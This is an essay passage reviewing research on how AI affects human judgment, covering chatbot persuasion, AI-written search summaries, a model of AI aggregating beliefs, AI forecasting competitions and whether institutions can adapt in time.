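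AI persuasion may do less harm than feared. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were paid volunteers whose conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and most voters would probably end the conversation sooner. Rival campaigns may also partly cancel each other out. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so they could leave people better informed in places where political advertising is already misleading. But a small effect that lasts for months could still matter if people talk to chatbots every day and one company decides what most of those chatbots argue.

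### Search results written by AI

Google now puts AI-written summaries above the ordinary results of many searches. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, measured how fast these summaries spread by sending Google about 11,400 real queries. The summaries were available in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 countries and territories in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that produced one rose from 42 to 67 per cent. For questions about COVID-19, the share rose from 1 to 66 per cent worldwide, apparently because Google changed its policy.

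The summaries varied less in content than ordinary search results. They linked to fewer obscure websites and to more sources that a media-rating service considers unreliable. Aral and his colleagues did not measure whether users reached worse conclusions, and a summary can be right even if one of its sources is poor. The paper also cites two experiments in which people using AI search took half as long as people using ordinary search. Those using AI search were about as accurate as the others when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

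They also cite a Pew analysis in which people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits when a summary appeared and 15 per cent when it didn't. Summaries may appear more often for questions that need no further reading, such as the boiling point of water, which would explain some of the difference. But if summaries do discourage people from opening other pages, fewer readers will notice when a summary is wrong. Millions of people might then make the same mistake, which is how shared sources can lead Condorcet's majority to the wrong answer.

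The spread of AI summaries looks much like the earlier pattern. The market made answers faster and easier to get, and spread them around the world in about a year, without clear evidence that they were better. A study could test this more directly by comparing how accurately people answer health questions with and without access to the summaries, which had not reached a few countries, including France and Turkey.

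### When an AI learns from people who learned from it

Search summaries repeat what people have written, and people who read the summaries then write new pages. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. In the model, everyone starts with one piece of evidence about an unknown number. They then repeatedly revise their estimates by averaging the beliefs of people they listen to, giving some weight to the AI's report as well. The AI updates its report from people's current beliefs.

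If a is the AI's report and m is its weighted average of people's beliefs, then:

next a = ρ × a + (1 − ρ) × m

A high ρ (the Greek letter rho) means that the AI changes slowly, and a low ρ means that it quickly follows current opinion.

Suppose two equally well-informed neighbourhoods estimate how far a river will rise. North's evidence suggests 100 centimetres and South's suggests 130, so the best combined estimate is 115. When they revise their estimates, North gives 80 per cent of the weight to its own view, and South gives 40 per cent to North's. Without AI, they eventually agree on 110, because North has too much influence. Adding an AI that weights both neighbourhoods equally and supplies half of everyone's new estimate raises the agreed estimate to about 114.4 if the AI updates slowly (ρ = 0.9), or about 112.6 if it updates quickly (ρ = 0.1).

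The slow AI does better because it preserves more of the original evidence, while the fast one soon repeats opinions that North has already influenced. Even the fast AI helps here, but only because its developers chose suitable weights. In practice, developers may not know who listens to whom or who relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when updating is too fast, no range of weights improves learning across all the plausible situations they consider, though such weights exist when updating is slow enough.

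Separate AI systems that learn from people with relevant local knowledge improve learning in every situation the model covers. Replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one topic. This is a reason to worry about a market in which most people use the same few products, which could arise because customers may prefer one convenient assistant to a dozen specialised ones.

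However, the model contains no data, and nobody in it receives new evidence after the start. A real AI can read a new river gauge or find a mistake in an old calculation, and this might matter more than the loop. The warning therefore applies to AI that mostly passes opinions around, and much less to AI that discovers things.

### The forecasting cup

Forecasting probably provides the best current evidence that AI can improve judgment about public affairs. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems predict events such as election results and oil prices. In September 2026 an AI won for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the *Hindustan Times* article "Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters".

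Jeffrey Liang built the winner specifically for forecasting by adapting the technology behind general chatbots. He estimates that it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

Simpler systems give some idea of what general AI can do with less help. In the spring 2026 cup, one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd against 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Many entrants answered only a few questions, however, and among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, 33rd place was below the middle. A purpose-built system from the start-up Preseen came third in the same cup. The Metaculus bot used an older model, so specialised design may explain only part of the gap. But *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, based on replies from 39 developers, concluded that once everyone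 has a leading model, the instructions and software around it make a much larger difference.

One victory is weak evidence of who forecasts better. A cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which discusses the spring results, describes people and AI as statistically tied. The human entrants also weren't necessarily the world's best. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a fairer comparison, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. The 0.26-point difference could easily be due to chance. But a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so good results still depend on which bots people use.

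The cup supports part of the default argument. General AI progress supplied most of the ability, and one person turned it into a first-rate tool in only a few weeks. A forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The result also weakens Dai's claim that AI lags wherever feedback is slow, at least for political questions that resolve within a few months. Nobody has yet had time to properly test AI forecasts of events several years away.

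But Liang still had to build something for the purpose, and a competition with clear scores gave him a reason to do it. There is no similar competition for ethical advice or for deciding whether to go to war. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, suggests that the main difficulty may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts.

### Benefits that come too late

Even if AI will eventually improve judgment by default, it may not do so in time for the most important decisions. Computers took decades to raise productivity because firms had to retrain people and reorganise their work. Suppose institutions need 15 years to adapt to AI and the benefits build up evenly. A government that faces its most important decisions after three years will have a fifth of the benefit. If AI follows the J-curve, where results get worse before they improve, the government could have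 no benefit by then, or could decide worse than before.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, the American government would have chosen a much riskier course.

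The danger comes from some things speeding up more than others. If technology advances ten times faster but people think and negotiate at the same speed, it is as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. American regulators met to consider the Pfizer vaccine for COVID-19 almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Using AI to analyse the trial faster would not have shortened the notice period.

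This argument depends on a forecast that could be wrong. If AI progresses more slowly than forecast, institutions will have longer to adapt, and any delay will do less harm. AI might also help them adapt faster than they adapted to computers. Google's summaries show how quickly access to AI can now grow, but hospitals and parliaments may not be able to change their procedures at the same speed.

A delay could also make good tools harder to introduce. Finnveden suggests that people may support a reliable method more readily before they know its results, because most expect the results to support their views. Two parties might agree today to use an impartial AI to estimate the effects of a tax. Once it has estimated that one party's plan would fail, that party has a reason to reject the AI.
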